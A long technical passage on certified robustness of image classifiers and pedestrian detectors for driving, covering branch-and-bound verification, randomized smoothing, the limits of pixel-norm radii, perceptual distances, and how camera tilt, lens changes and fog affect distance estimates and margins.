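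This splitting into cases is called branch and bound. Each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so verifiers keep the ranges as narrow as they can before splitting. Linear bound propagation narrows them by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input instead of two fixed numbers, which preserves some of the connection between h₁ and h₂. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools in 2025 had largely converged on combining this method with branch and bound and running it on graphics processors.

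A verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer before the time limit. Each run tests one radius, so finding the largest one that can be certified takes several runs. In 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, no exact method had gone beyond networks with about 100,000 units, and then only after training that limited what the networks could learn. The 2025 competition included larger problems:

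| Problem set | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Traffic signs, mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Collins Aerospace network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |
| VGG16, photographs from ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 |

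These are the sizes of the problems that tools were asked to solve, and a tool scores nothing for a problem it doesn't solve. Size alone is also a poor guide to difficulty, since some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformers, a type of network that newer detectors often use, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. All the sets in the table except the aircraft and CIFAR-100 networks were in a secondary track, because fewer than half the competing teams voted to include them in the main one.

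Three of the problem sets concern driving. The traffic-sign networks classify images between 30 and 64 pixels wide, and the most accurate network classifies 96% of German signs correctly. The set's designers chose three images per network and five L-infinity radii from 1 to 15 (presumably brightness levels out of 255), and they allowed up to eight minutes per problem. Another set combines a network that generates images of a vehicle ahead with one that estimates the vehicle's distance. The tool must show that the estimate stays close to the distance used to generate the image. It has to consider only five input numbers, but any proof applies only to generated images of at most 64 by 64 pixels.

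The third set uses a reduced version of the detector YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and predicts 845 boxes. The property holds if, for every permitted change, at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence. This suits emergency braking, where detecting the object matters more than outlining it exactly. But these problems differ greatly from verifying the network in a car. A 1920 by 1080 camera frame has nearly 800 times as many pixels, and the property covers the raw boxes before the detector removes duplicates.

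The proofs also depend on the software that produces them. Kaulen and colleagues counted wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples for three of the seven ranked tools on the main track. When they accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth, five tools had such errors. Most of the errors came from a tool that relies on sampling and doesn't claim sound proofs, while the winning tool had none under either rule. They allowed the tolerance because the same input could give slightly different outputs on different hardware. An engineer who verifies a network on a server would need to check that the chip in the car, which may round numbers differently, computes the same function.

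One way to handle larger networks is to leave their internals out of the proof. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* replaces the network with a table of its error rates for each environment and uses it to verify the vehicle's behaviour. For an aircraft taxiing by camera, the heading estimate was right on 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones, so each condition had its own table. This method works for a network of any size, but it doesn't measure the distance to the decision boundary, and the result depends on how well the test images represent each condition.

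### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gets a certificate for a large network by changing how the network is used. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues certify an image as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to 100 copies and take the network's most common answer as the candidate.
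2. Repeat this with 100,000 new copies and count how often the network gives that answer.
3. From the count, calculate a value p that the true probability of the answer reaches or exceeds, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the answer with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise return no answer.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. Changing a single colour value by just over half its range would be a change of that size.

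The formula assumes the worst boundary that the measured probability p allows. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, with 99% of it on the pedestrian side, and changing the image moves the whole cloud. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) explain in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* that after a change of length ‖δ‖, the share on the pedestrian side is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). The share falls to this minimum when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the movement. In that case, pedestrian remains the majority answer until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, which is σΦ⁻¹(p) away.

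For a linear two-class classifier, smoothing does not change any of the predictions, and the formula gives the exact distance |w·x + b|/‖w‖ if p is exact. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the class probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. The method does not need access to the network's weights, so the certificate must hold for every network with the same probabilities.

#### What the guarantee covers

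With 99.9% confidence, no change to that image smaller than R, even one chosen by an attacker, alters the smoothed classifier's answer. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the random noise samples gave a misleading count. Among 10,000 certified test images, up to ten certificates could be invalid on average. The 0.1% does not measure how often the car misses pedestrians, because the procedure can certify a wrong answer just as readily as a right one.

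The certificate doesn't apply to the original network, so the car has to run the smoothed version. Smoothing needs a network that stays accurate under heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of test images, and on 49% it was both right and certified to a radius of 0.5. More noise gives larger radii but lowers accuracy. At σ = 1.00, the classifier was right on 44% of images and certified to a radius of 3.0 on 12%.

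Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) point out in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* that at fixed noise the largest possible radius doesn't grow with the number of pixels, so the certified region fills a rapidly shrinking part of the image space as images get larger. Cohen and colleagues had argued that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise, which allows a larger σ. This helps less with a distant pedestrian who covers a few dozen pixels than with a person who fills the frame. Pfrommer and colleagues first reduce each image to its main patterns of variation, then add noise to the reduced version. Their certificate therefore also covers any change that the reduction removes, which greatly enlarged the certified regions on two sets of small images.

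#### The cost on a vehicle

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds in 2019, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel 1.5 kilometres. Faster chips shorten this time but don't reduce the number of evaluations, which limits the radius even when every noisy copy gets the same answer. At 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.25, 100 copies with the same answer certify a radius of at most 0.38. The procedure needs at least 688 such copies to reach p = 0.99 and the radius of 0.58.

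Engineers can do this work in advance on recorded images and use fewer copies in the car, where the system needs only the answer. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues obtained an answer in 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. At ten frames per second, 100 copies per frame requires 1,000 network evaluations per second. An attacker could also force frequent abstentions with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, so the car would need a safe response when it gets no answer.

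### Certificates for detectors

Noise can change the number, order and edges of the boxes a detector returns. Duplicate removal adds to the problem because a small change in two scores can decide which box is kept. Averaging the edges over noisy copies of the image works poorly because a few extreme values can shift the mean a lot. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the median instead and treats the whole detector, including duplicate removal, as a single function.

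They certified against changes smaller than 0.36, using noise with σ = 0.25. The calculation used for classifiers then shows that the median for the changed image lies between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles for the original, apart from a small allowance for sampling. If the left edge of the pedestrian's box falls between pixel columns 410 and 418 in the middle 85% of noisy copies, no permitted change can move its median outside that range. The same calculation bounds the other three edges and the class label.

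To compare the copies, the method has to match their boxes. Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by class and by position in a 3 by 3 grid, sort each group by location and fill missing places with infinity. If a place is empty in more than about 7.5% of copies, its upper bound is infinite and the box may disappear under attack. Otherwise, they take whichever of the 16 combinations of extreme edges overlaps least with the true box. The certificate requires an overlap of at least 0.5, measured as the shared area divided by the area the two boxes cover together.

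Distant people are hard to certify under this rule. Suppose the median box is exactly right but each edge could move by 8 pixels. For a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, the worst overlap is 0.504, which just passes. For a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall, it is 0.14, which fails.

Chiang and colleagues got weak results in 2020 when they tested the detector YOLOv3 on 5,000 COCO images, with 2,000 noisy copies of each. They scored it by average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of reported boxes that are correct. The plain detector scored 49%, the smoothed one scored 32%, and the certified score was only about 4%. The smoothed and certified scores also depended on a separate network that first removed most of the noise. Without it, they fell to 9% and below 1%.

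An attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects it detected by only 1.1%, so Chiang and colleagues concluded that the certificate is probably very loose. But the attack estimated its direction from only five noisy samples per step, so part of the gap between the certificate and the attack's result may be due to the weakness of the attack.

For braking, an engineer could certify the answer to a simpler yes-or-no question, whether there is a pedestrian box in the car's path. The formula for classifiers makes no assumption about the function it smooths, so that function could be the whole detector followed by this question. If at least 99% of noisy copies give "yes", with the required confidence, the radius is again 0.58, and the order and exact edges of the boxes no longer matter. The certificate would not establish how far away the pedestrian is, and the detector would still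 have to find small figures through heavy noise.

The table compares the methods, with costs as reported in the studies above.

| Method | Type of bound | Cost per image | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks (DeepFool, PGD) | Upper bound | From a few gradient steps to 100,000 | Any network that allows gradients |
| Score margin divided by a Lipschitz constant | Lower bound, certain | One evaluation once the constant is known | Useful mainly for networks designed to have a small constant |
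| Layer-by-layer verification | Lower bound, certain if the tool and arithmetic are sound | Time limits of 100 to 480 seconds per radius in the image tests cited | Driving problems in 2025 used images up to 64 by 64 pixels |
| Randomized smoothing | Lower bound for the smoothed classifier, 99.9% confidence | 100,000 evaluations to certify, 100 or more to answer | Large classifiers; 49% of ImageNet images certified to 0.5 in 2019 |
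| Median smoothing | Bounds on box edges and labels, 99.999% confidence per bound | 2,000 evaluations | Full detectors; certified average precision of about 4% on COCO in 2020 |

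## What that distance assumes about the space of images

A certified radius can include images that a car will never encounter and images that no longer show a pedestrian. Whether it does depends on how well the norm matches the differences between images that matter on the road.

### How large a radius of 0.58 is

In the example above, randomized smoothing gave a certified radius of 0.58. ImageNet classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, which contain 150,528 colour values. A change of length 0.58, spread evenly over them, alters each value by 0.58/√150,528 = 0.0015, or about 0.4 of a grey level on the 0 to 255 scale, which is too small for an 8-bit camera to record. Raising every value by 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice, is a change of length 0.01 × √150,528 = 3.9. The certificate does not cover this change because it is nearly seven times the radius.

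A change can also be concentrated in one place. Suppose a distant pedestrian in dark clothes covers 10 by 25 pixels at night and differs from the road behind her by 0.02 in each colour value, about five grey levels. Painting her out changes 750 values by 0.02 each, a total distance of 0.02 × √750 = 0.55. If the network has a certified radius of 0.58 on this image, it must also answer "pedestrian" for the empty road, so raising the radius above 0.55 would make this detector worse.

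The table adds a third case, in which a pedestrian 100 pixels tall moves one pixel sideways in front of a wall that differs from her coat by 0.5.

| Change to a 224 by 224 image | L2 length | L-infinity length | Is there still a pedestrian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by 0.01 | 3.9 | 0.01 | Yes |
| A pedestrian moves sideways by one pixel | 12.2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| A faint pedestrian disappears | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |

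Changing the norm solves only part of this problem. An L-infinity radius of 0.015 would cover the brightness change and exclude the disappearance. The radius would have to reach 0.5 to cover the sideways movement, and a change of that size can turn any image into plain grey. A classifier could keep its labels constant under such changes only if it gave every image the same label.

Borji (2022) points out in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that a slight shift or rotation can be almost invisible but large in these norms, while removing a few important edges is a small change that can alter what people see. The norms weight every pixel equally, but people rely heavily on edges and outlines. Examples in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) show that changes of similar length can affect what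 people see very differently. A picture of a ship altered by 1.12 could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse altered by 1.2 was still clearly a horse.

The L2 length of a change also depends on image resolution. For a uniform change, it grows with the square root of the number of values in the image, so the brightness change of 0.01 has length 3.9 at 224 by 224 pixels and 25 at 1920 by 1080. A radius therefore means little without the image size. Dividing the radius by that square root gives the typical change per value, which engineers can compare across cameras.

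A change larger than the certified radius isn't necessarily dangerous. Random noise with a standard deviation of one grey level has length 1.5, more than twice the radius, yet the smoothed classifier votes over copies of the image with noise 64 times as strong. Because random noise points in no particular direction, noise of one grey level typically moves the image only about 0.004 towards a flat boundary, despite its length. An attack moves the image straight towards the boundary. Engineers can't tell from the radius alone whether a change in brightness behaves more like noise or more like an attack, so they have to test that separately.

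### A limit on every classifier

Better training can't enlarge the radius without limit, at least when every possible image counts equally, as Dai and Gifford (2021) proved in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*. Their theorem covers images of n by n pixels with h colour channels and b bits per value. It applies to any class that contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. At most one of a classifier's classes can contain more than half.

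In the L2 norm, the share of images in such a class that keep their label under every change of length d is less than r, where

d = √(2 ln(2/r)) + 2n√h/2^b.

For n = 224, three channels, 8 bits and r = 0.01, this gives d = 3.3 + 3.0 = 6.3, so more than 99% of the images in the class are within 6.3 of an image with a different label. Two images with random values are about 159 apart on average, so 6.3 is 4% of the average distance. For a square image with as many pixels as a 1920 by 1080 frame, d rises to 22.7, but the average distance rises to about 1,020, so the ratio falls to 2.2%.

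The argument is easiest to follow when the size of a change is the number of values that differ. Dai and Gifford treat all possible images as points and link two points if the images differ in exactly one value. Suppose we start with the robust images in a class, meaning those that keep their label under any k changes, and add every image within k links of them. The enlarged set must still lie inside the class, but it grows very quickly as k increases. If the robust images made up more than a small share of the class, the enlarged set would be bigger than the class, which is impossible. In the 224 by 224 example, changing 634 of the 150,528 values is enough to relabel more than 99% of the images.

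The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so it also applies to networks that don't exist yet. Its use in a safety argument is limited because it weights all pixel arrays equally, and almost all of them look like static. Photographs are such a tiny share of the total that every photograph of a pedestrian could belong to the robust 1%. Dai and Gifford mention an earlier bound for images from a generative model, which are closer to photographs, but its value depends on the generator. Their own bound is also consistent with existing certificates, since both 0.58 and the radius of 3.0 that Cohen and colleagues reached on some ImageNet images are below 6.3.

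The theorem applies equally to a person who labels images on a screen, and Dai and Gifford use this to question whether complete robustness is desirable. They draw the outline of a parachute over a photograph and over random static. The outline alters few values, but people see a parachute in both. In the same way, 634 values are enough to redraw about 211 pixels, roughly the outline of a person 30 pixels wide and 75 tall. A pedestrian detector should change its answer when such an outline appears. (In the L2 norm a strong outline can exceed 6.3, so Dai and Gifford offer this reading only for norms that count or add up the changes.)

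Their bound can't be much lower for all classifiers, because one classifier they describe comes within a constant factor of it. That classifier adds up all the values in an image and gives one answer for dark images and another for bright ones. For L2, the factor depends on the number of bits. High robustness is therefore possible when the classes differ in overall brightness, but that doesn't help with finding pedestrians.

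### Distances between and within classes

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tested a related hypothesis that robustness increases with the ratio of the distance between images of different classes to the distance between images of the same class. If classes are compact and far apart, there is more room for the boundary between them.

They built three datasets, each with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class:

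- Style classes: the same photographs with different editing styles, so two images in one class often differ more than two versions of one photograph in different classes.
- Content classes: 11 ordinary ImageNet categories, with a ratio that Li and colleagues tentatively place in the middle.
- Band classes: random pixels whose brightness stays within one of 11 bands, so images in different classes are further apart on average than images in the same class.

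Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network from scratch on each set and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every value by the same amount in a single step. The style classifier was the least robust and the band classifier the most, as the hypothesis predicts. When they made the bands overlap, robustness fell.

The overlap test is the more convincing of the two because it changes the separation but keeps the same kind of image. The three main datasets differ in many other ways, and a network can sort the bands by brightness alone. The attack was also deliberately weak, so a stronger one might narrow the differences or change the order. Li and colleagues leave a test with precisely controlled ratios to future work.

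If the hypothesis is right, whole camera frames are a difficult case. Two street scenes whose pixel values typically differ by 0.3 are 0.3 × 388 = 116 apart at 224 by 224 pixels, even if both contain a pedestrian. Removing a clearly visible person of 20 by 50 pixels, who differs from the background by 0.3, changes the image by only 16. Frames with a pedestrian are then much further from one another than from the same scenes without the pedestrian. In a crop around the person, the background contributes less to the distance, so the change from removing the person should be larger relative to the distance between scenes.

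### The measured boundary around photographs

Neither the theorem nor the ratio gives the distance from a particular photograph to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues measured that distance on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes such as cars, dogs and ships, each with 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 color values. They tested two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers add attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. The attacks here changed images by up to length 0.5.

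For 100 test images, ten per class, they searched for the shortest change that caused any wrong answer. They then repeated the search, requiring each new change to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions. Pixel values had to stay between 0 and 1. They also located the boundary between these directions by searching along 100 random mixtures of them. As with any attack, the distances found are upper bounds on the shortest ones.

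The search stopped after finding 50 directions for each image, so the total number is unknown. The distance grew slowly from one direction to the next, mostly over the first few. The table shows how accuracy fell as Paiton and colleagues moved the images further along the first and tenth directions.

| Length of change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
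|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

With ordinary training, a change of 0.5 along any of the first ten directions gave a wrong answer for every image. This is evidence against an early explanation that such failures come from small, isolated pockets in the space of images. An attacker has many ways to cross the boundary, and blocking one leaves the others open.

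Along random mixtures of the 50 directions, the boundary was usually about as close as along the directions themselves, although in some images it was much further away. Paiton and colleagues could report distances only where the line met the boundary before any pixel value left the permitted range. That happened with at least 40% of the mixtures for the network with ordinary training and at least 60% for the other. The 50 directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 independent directions, and the search chose them because the boundary was near. So the result doesn't imply that the boundary is close in most directions, and a small random change is still unlikely to reach it.

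#### Training, architecture and accuracy

The two architectures had similar boundary distances when trained the same way. Adversarial training affected the distance much more than architecture did, and the larger network gained somewhat more from it. Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter. Paiton and colleagues measured this at up to ten boundary points for each of 50 images. A flatter boundary probably suits attacks like DeepFool, which rely on linear approximations.

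Accuracy was a poor guide to boundary distance. In the table, the network with the nearer boundary is more accurate on unaltered images. Adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary but raised the error rate on those images from 4.75% to 9.17%. In a pedestrian detector, a similar increase in errors could use up so much of the permitted miss rate that the larger margin is not worth it, since most pedestrians appear in images that nobody has attacked.

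Adversarial training also changed which wrong classes lay near an image. For most classes, the 50 directions led to a wider variety of wrong classes, which were less related to what the image showed. A boundary distance treats all wrong answers alike, but for braking, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist matters much less than mistaking one for road. Engineers should therefore measure the distance to "no person" separately.

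#### The amount of boundary near the data

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, measure how much decision boundary a region contains. They scatter random points through the region, for example around the training images, and use a quick attack to estimate what share of them lie within a small distance of the boundary. For small distances, this share is roughly proportional to the boundary's area. The estimate tends to be too low because the attack can miss a nearby boundary.

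On three sets of small images, Burfitt and colleagues found that convolutional networks with less boundary were more accurate. The relationship was less stable for fully connected networks, which ignore the layout of the pixels. These findings are compatible with the accuracy results in the table because Burfitt and colleagues varied dropout, which switches off random units during training, while Paiton and colleagues compared ordinary with adversarial training. Networks with less boundary can be more accurate in the first comparison even if adversarial training lowers accuracy in the second.

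The measure could help a team choose between two similar versions of a detector, but it averages over many points, so it can't give the margin for a pedestrian in a particular frame.

Burfitt and colleagues also discuss how, under certain conditions, the distances between random points become nearly equal as the number of values per point grows, as it does with larger images. "Near" and "far" then lose much of their meaning. In the CIFAR-10 training set, though, the largest distance between two images is about 11 times the smallest, so real photographs are far from that limit, at least at this size.

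### From small photographs to camera frames

The distances for CIFAR-10 can't be applied directly to a car's camera. A 1920 by 1080 frame has 2,025 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so a change with the same typical size per value is 45 times as long, and the CIFAR-10 distance of 0.25 would correspond to about 11. But a detector's boundary distance may not grow in the same proportion, and the largest distance that smoothing can certify at a fixed noise level doesn't grow at all.

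The distances differ greatly even between two sets of small images. Paiton and colleagues repeated their measurements on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With ordinary training, reducing accuracy to about 2% required a change of length 2 along the first direction, compared with 0.25 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST images contain only 784 values each, so the number of values can't explain the difference. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Many values in these images are already close to black or white, so they can change only a little before leaving the permitted range.

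Classifying CIFAR-10 images is also a different task from detecting pedestrians. Each CIFAR-10 image has one label for the whole picture, and the main experiment used 100 images that the networks classified correctly. A detector has to find a small figure in a large scene, so the nearest boundary could involve the pedestrian, her background or the removal of duplicate boxes.

A team could apply this procedure to its own detector by taking recorded frames at the distances from the braking calculation and searching for several perpendicular changes that make the detector stop detecting a pedestrian. Each additional direction needs another full search. The results would show whether a defence has moved the boundary farther away in general or only in the direction of one familiar attack.

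### Norm certificates as a minimum check

A defender of norm certificates can accept all this and still find them useful. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, explain that the real aim is to give images with the same meaning the same class. Only a person can judge meaning, so researchers use a norm as a substitute. Within a small enough radius, people can't tell the images apart, so the network's classification shouldn't change. If it does, the network has failed a very easy test, but passing that test is little evidence that the network can handle fog, movement or unusual clothes.

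Borji defines robustness more broadly, as keeping the right answer under any change that doesn't alter the correct label. Such changes include blur, rotation and shifts, so changes too small to see are only part of the problem. His essay, which he calls a personal view, is harsher than the minimum-check position. It argues that limiting the size of changes has steered researchers towards kinds of network that may never solve the problem. He also points out that an attack on a traffic sign doesn't have to be invisible, because there may be nobody there to notice it.

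The minimum-check position seems right about what a failure proves, but the check needs a suitable radius. A change within a radius of 0.55 can erase the faint pedestrian, so a test set that includes her needs a smaller radius, perhaps a separate one for each image. The check also has a drawback if the team can pass it only by training in a way that increases ordinary errors.

### Distances based on human perception

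Another response is to replace the norm with a distance that better matches human perception. LPIPS, a widely used example, feeds two images through a fixed neural network and compares the outputs of several layers at each position. It weights the differences to match people's judgements of similarity, averages their squares over all positions, sums over the layers and takes the square root. Voráček and Hein cite evidence that LPIPS agrees with human perception better than pixel norms do, and tracks the severity of common image corruptions better than L2 does.

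Voráček and Hein also obtained certificates in this distance, the first to their knowledge. Their classifier stores several prototypes for each class and gives an image the class of the nearest one. If an image is 0.3 from the nearest "pedestrian" prototype and 0.7 from the nearest prototype of any other class, a change of size r can increase the first distance and reduce the second by at most r each. The answer therefore can't change until 2r reaches the gap of 0.4, so the certified radius is 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the share of images they could certify was higher than the accuracy other researchers had measured under attack for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

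The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which requires that the direct distance between two images never exceed the distance by way of a third. LPIPS satisfies it, but its squared version would not. A new metric needs a proof of whatever property its certificate uses. This method also requires a particular kind of classifier, so it doesn't certify a manufacturer's existing detector.

The distance's agreement with human judgement must be tested separately on driving images. LPIPS averages over positions, and the faint pedestrian occupies only 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image. If her disappearance produced a difference of 1 at those positions and none elsewhere, one layer would contribute √0.005 = 0.07. A difference of 0.1 across the whole picture, perhaps from a change in road texture, would contribute 0.1. This calculation ignores how deeper layers spread information between positions, but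 it shows how a perceptual distance can be smaller when a person disappears than when the road surface changes. Developers would have to collect human judgements about small, dark and half-hidden pedestrians and check that no image without the person falls inside the radius. Measuring the distance on a crop around her might help.

The network that computes the distance may also be easy to fool. Unless its design limits how fast its output can change, as LipSim's does, an attacker might find a change to the image that people see clearly but that produces only a small distance. A perceptual radius of 0.2 also has no physical unit, so an engineer can't tell from it how far the camera can tilt or how low the sun can be before the detector misses the pedestrian.

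## Camera position, projection and physical changes to the image

A margin stated in degrees of tilt or metres of visibility requires a model of how the physical change alters the pixels. For tilt, that model is the camera's geometry. A car without radar also needs this geometry for braking, because it has to use a pedestrian's position in the image to work out how far away they are.

### Distance from a single image

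In the pinhole model, all light passes through a single point on its way to a flat sensor. A point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears f·X/Z pixels to the right of the image centre and f·Y/Z pixels below it, where f is the focal length in pixels. All points along one ray of light land on the same pixel, so the pixel alone doesn't determine Z.

If the road is flat, the position of a pedestrian's feet in the image gives their distance Z. For a camera looking horizontally from h metres above the road, the feet appear v = f·h/Z pixels below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels, so Z = f·h/v. With f = 1000 pixels and h = 1.3 metres, feet 27.7 metres away appear 47 pixels below the horizon.

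Suppose the camera tilts down by 0.5° and the software doesn't correct for it. The scene moves up in the image by 1000 × tan 0.5° = 8.7 pixels. The feet are then only 38.2 pixels below the row the software uses as the horizon, so the estimated distance is 34 metres. If the camera tilts up by 0.5° instead, the estimate is 23.4 metres.

Overestimating the distance is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose the system brakes as late as it can, when the estimate falls to 20.7 metres, the distance the car needs to stop once the system has collected its frames. With the camera tilted down, the true distance is then 18.2 metres, which is 2.5 metres too short, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h.

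The error in the estimated distance grows roughly with the square of the true distance. A downward tilt that adds about 1.5 metres to the estimate at 14 metres adds about 25 metres at 50 metres. A longer focal length doesn't reduce the error, because it enlarges the shift in the image by the same factor as the gap between the person's feet and the horizon.

### Slopes, loads and new cars

Tilt is one of several changes that can break the formula's assumptions. The table shows the distance the software would report for a pedestrian at 27.7 metres if it still assumed a level camera, a flat road, f = 1000 and h = 1.3.

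| Uncorrected change | Shift of the feet | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Camera tilts down by 0.5° | 8.7 pixels towards the horizon | 34.0 m |
| Camera tilts up by 0.5° | 8.7 pixels away from it | 23.4 m |
| Road ahead rises 1% more steeply than the road under the car | 10 pixels towards it | 35.2 m |
| Camera is at 1.4 m instead of 1.3 m | 3.6 pixels away from it | 25.7 m |
| Focal length is 950 pixels instead of 1000 | 2.3 pixels towards it | 29.2 m |

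Error arises when the road's gradient changes between the car and the pedestrian, but not on a constant slope, because the car tilts with the road.

In a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, a height difference of only 24 millimetres between the front and back tilts the car by 0.5°. Heavy luggage lowers the back and tilts the camera up, which makes a pedestrian seem closer, so the car brakes early. Braking lowers the front and tilts the camera down, so the pedestrian seems to move further away just as the system has to decide whether to keep braking.

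Calibration measures the focal length, the lens distortion and the angles at which the camera is mounted. A workshop can do this with a printed target, and should repeat it after replacing a windscreen that holds the camera. Software can estimate the camera's tilt while the car is moving from the point where straight lane markings appear to meet, which lies on the horizon if the road is flat. Averaging this estimate over many frames would correct for the tilt caused by luggage, but the front of the car dips and recovers too quickly for the average to follow.

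Lens distortion matters most near the edge of the image. In a common model, a point at distance r from the centre moves to r(1 + kr²), with r in units of the focal length. If k = −0.1, a point 30° off the axis moves inwards by 19 pixels, while a point 50 pixels from the centre hardly moves. Uncorrected distortion therefore has little effect on the estimated distance to a person in the lane ahead, but it can misplace a person approaching from the side.

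A change of vehicle model is harder to correct for. Engineers can enter a new camera height in the formula, but a network that predicts distance directly may have learned the old height and lens from its training images. A person 1.7 metres tall at a distance of 27.7 metres is 61 pixels tall in the image with a focal length of 1000 pixels, and 43 pixels tall with a focal length of 700. A network trained with the first lens that estimated distance from size alone would place her at about 40 metres with the second.

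*NCGR* (2026) describes a method of correcting for displaced cameras in BEVFormer, a network that combines several cameras' images into a map of the objects around the car. The tests moved selected cameras by up to 0.1 metres and rotated them about each axis, with the maximum rotation ranging from 3° to 15°. BEVFormer had better detection scores with the correction than without it at every level and for every set of cameras. These rotations are large for a braking system. A 3° tilt shifts the image by 52 pixels, which would put the feet of the pedestrian 27.7 metres away above the expected horizon. The tests changed only the cameras' position and orientation, so they don't show how a detector performs with a different lens.

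Much smaller movements can change the network's answer. At f = 1000, a rotation of 0.06° shifts the image by about one pixel. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that modern classifiers still fail under such tiny shifts, including classifiers designed to be insensitive to them. When a real camera turns, part of the scene leaves the view and something new enters, but some of those designs assume that whatever leaves one side of the image returns on the other.

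### Margins in physical units

A margin in degrees has an advantage over one in pixel values because engineers can compare it with the tilt they expect on the road. If the network's output is stable up to 2° of tilt, and luggage, braking and mounting errors together tilt the camera by at most 1.5°, the reserve is 0.5°.

Fog can be treated in the same way. In a simple model, fog changes a pixel's value from J to tJ + (1 − t)A, where A is the brightness of the fog and t = e^(−βZ) is the share of light that gets through from an object Z metres away. The density β is about 3 divided by the visibility in metres. With visibility of 100 metres, t is 0.44 at 27.7 metres, so a pedestrian's coat that differs from the wall behind it by 0.30 in clear air differs by only 0.13 in fog. With visibility of 50 metres, the difference is 0.06. An engineer could state the margin as the lowest visibility at which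 the network still detects the pedestrian.

The easiest way to look for such a limit is to alter test images and count the errors. Corruption tests usually apply blur, noise or artificial weather at fixed strengths and report average accuracy. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) warns that methods that improve these averages often fail when an attacker chooses the strength or angle.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, used a harsher test, rotating each image by 100 random angles within ±30° and keeping the rotation with the highest error score. Accuracy fell from 91% to 26% on the small CIFAR-10 photographs and from 76% to 56% on ImageNet. Accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST) fell from 99% to 3% with shifts of up to four pixels in each direction. Testing 100 angles still leaves the angles between them unchecked,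 and only a certificate covers the whole range.

### Smoothing over angles

Randomized smoothing also works for rotation if the noise applies to the angle instead of the pixels. The network classifies many copies of the image, each rotated by a random angle from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer wins. The noise has one dimension, however many pixels the image contains. The formula σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is again the lower bound on the probability of the winning answer, gives a certified radius in degrees. With σ = 30° and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 30° × 1.28 ≈ 38°.

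The proof requires rotations to compose, which means that rotating an image by γ and then by β must give the same result as rotating it once by β + γ. Rotations of digital images don't satisfy this because a rotated pixel usually falls between positions on the original grid, and software has to interpolate its value by taking a weighted average of neighbouring pixels.

Interpolation can blur an image so that reversing a shift or rotation doesn't restore the original. For example, shifting the row 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 half a pixel to the right by averaging neighbouring values gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0. Shifting it back gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, which differs from the original by an L2 distance of 0.61. Rounding to 256 brightness levels adds an error of up to 0.002 per value, or an L2 distance of up to 0.76 across a 224 by 224 colour image. The network may classify the blurred and original versions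 differently, so proving that the rotated image's classification is stable doesn't prove that the original has the same class.

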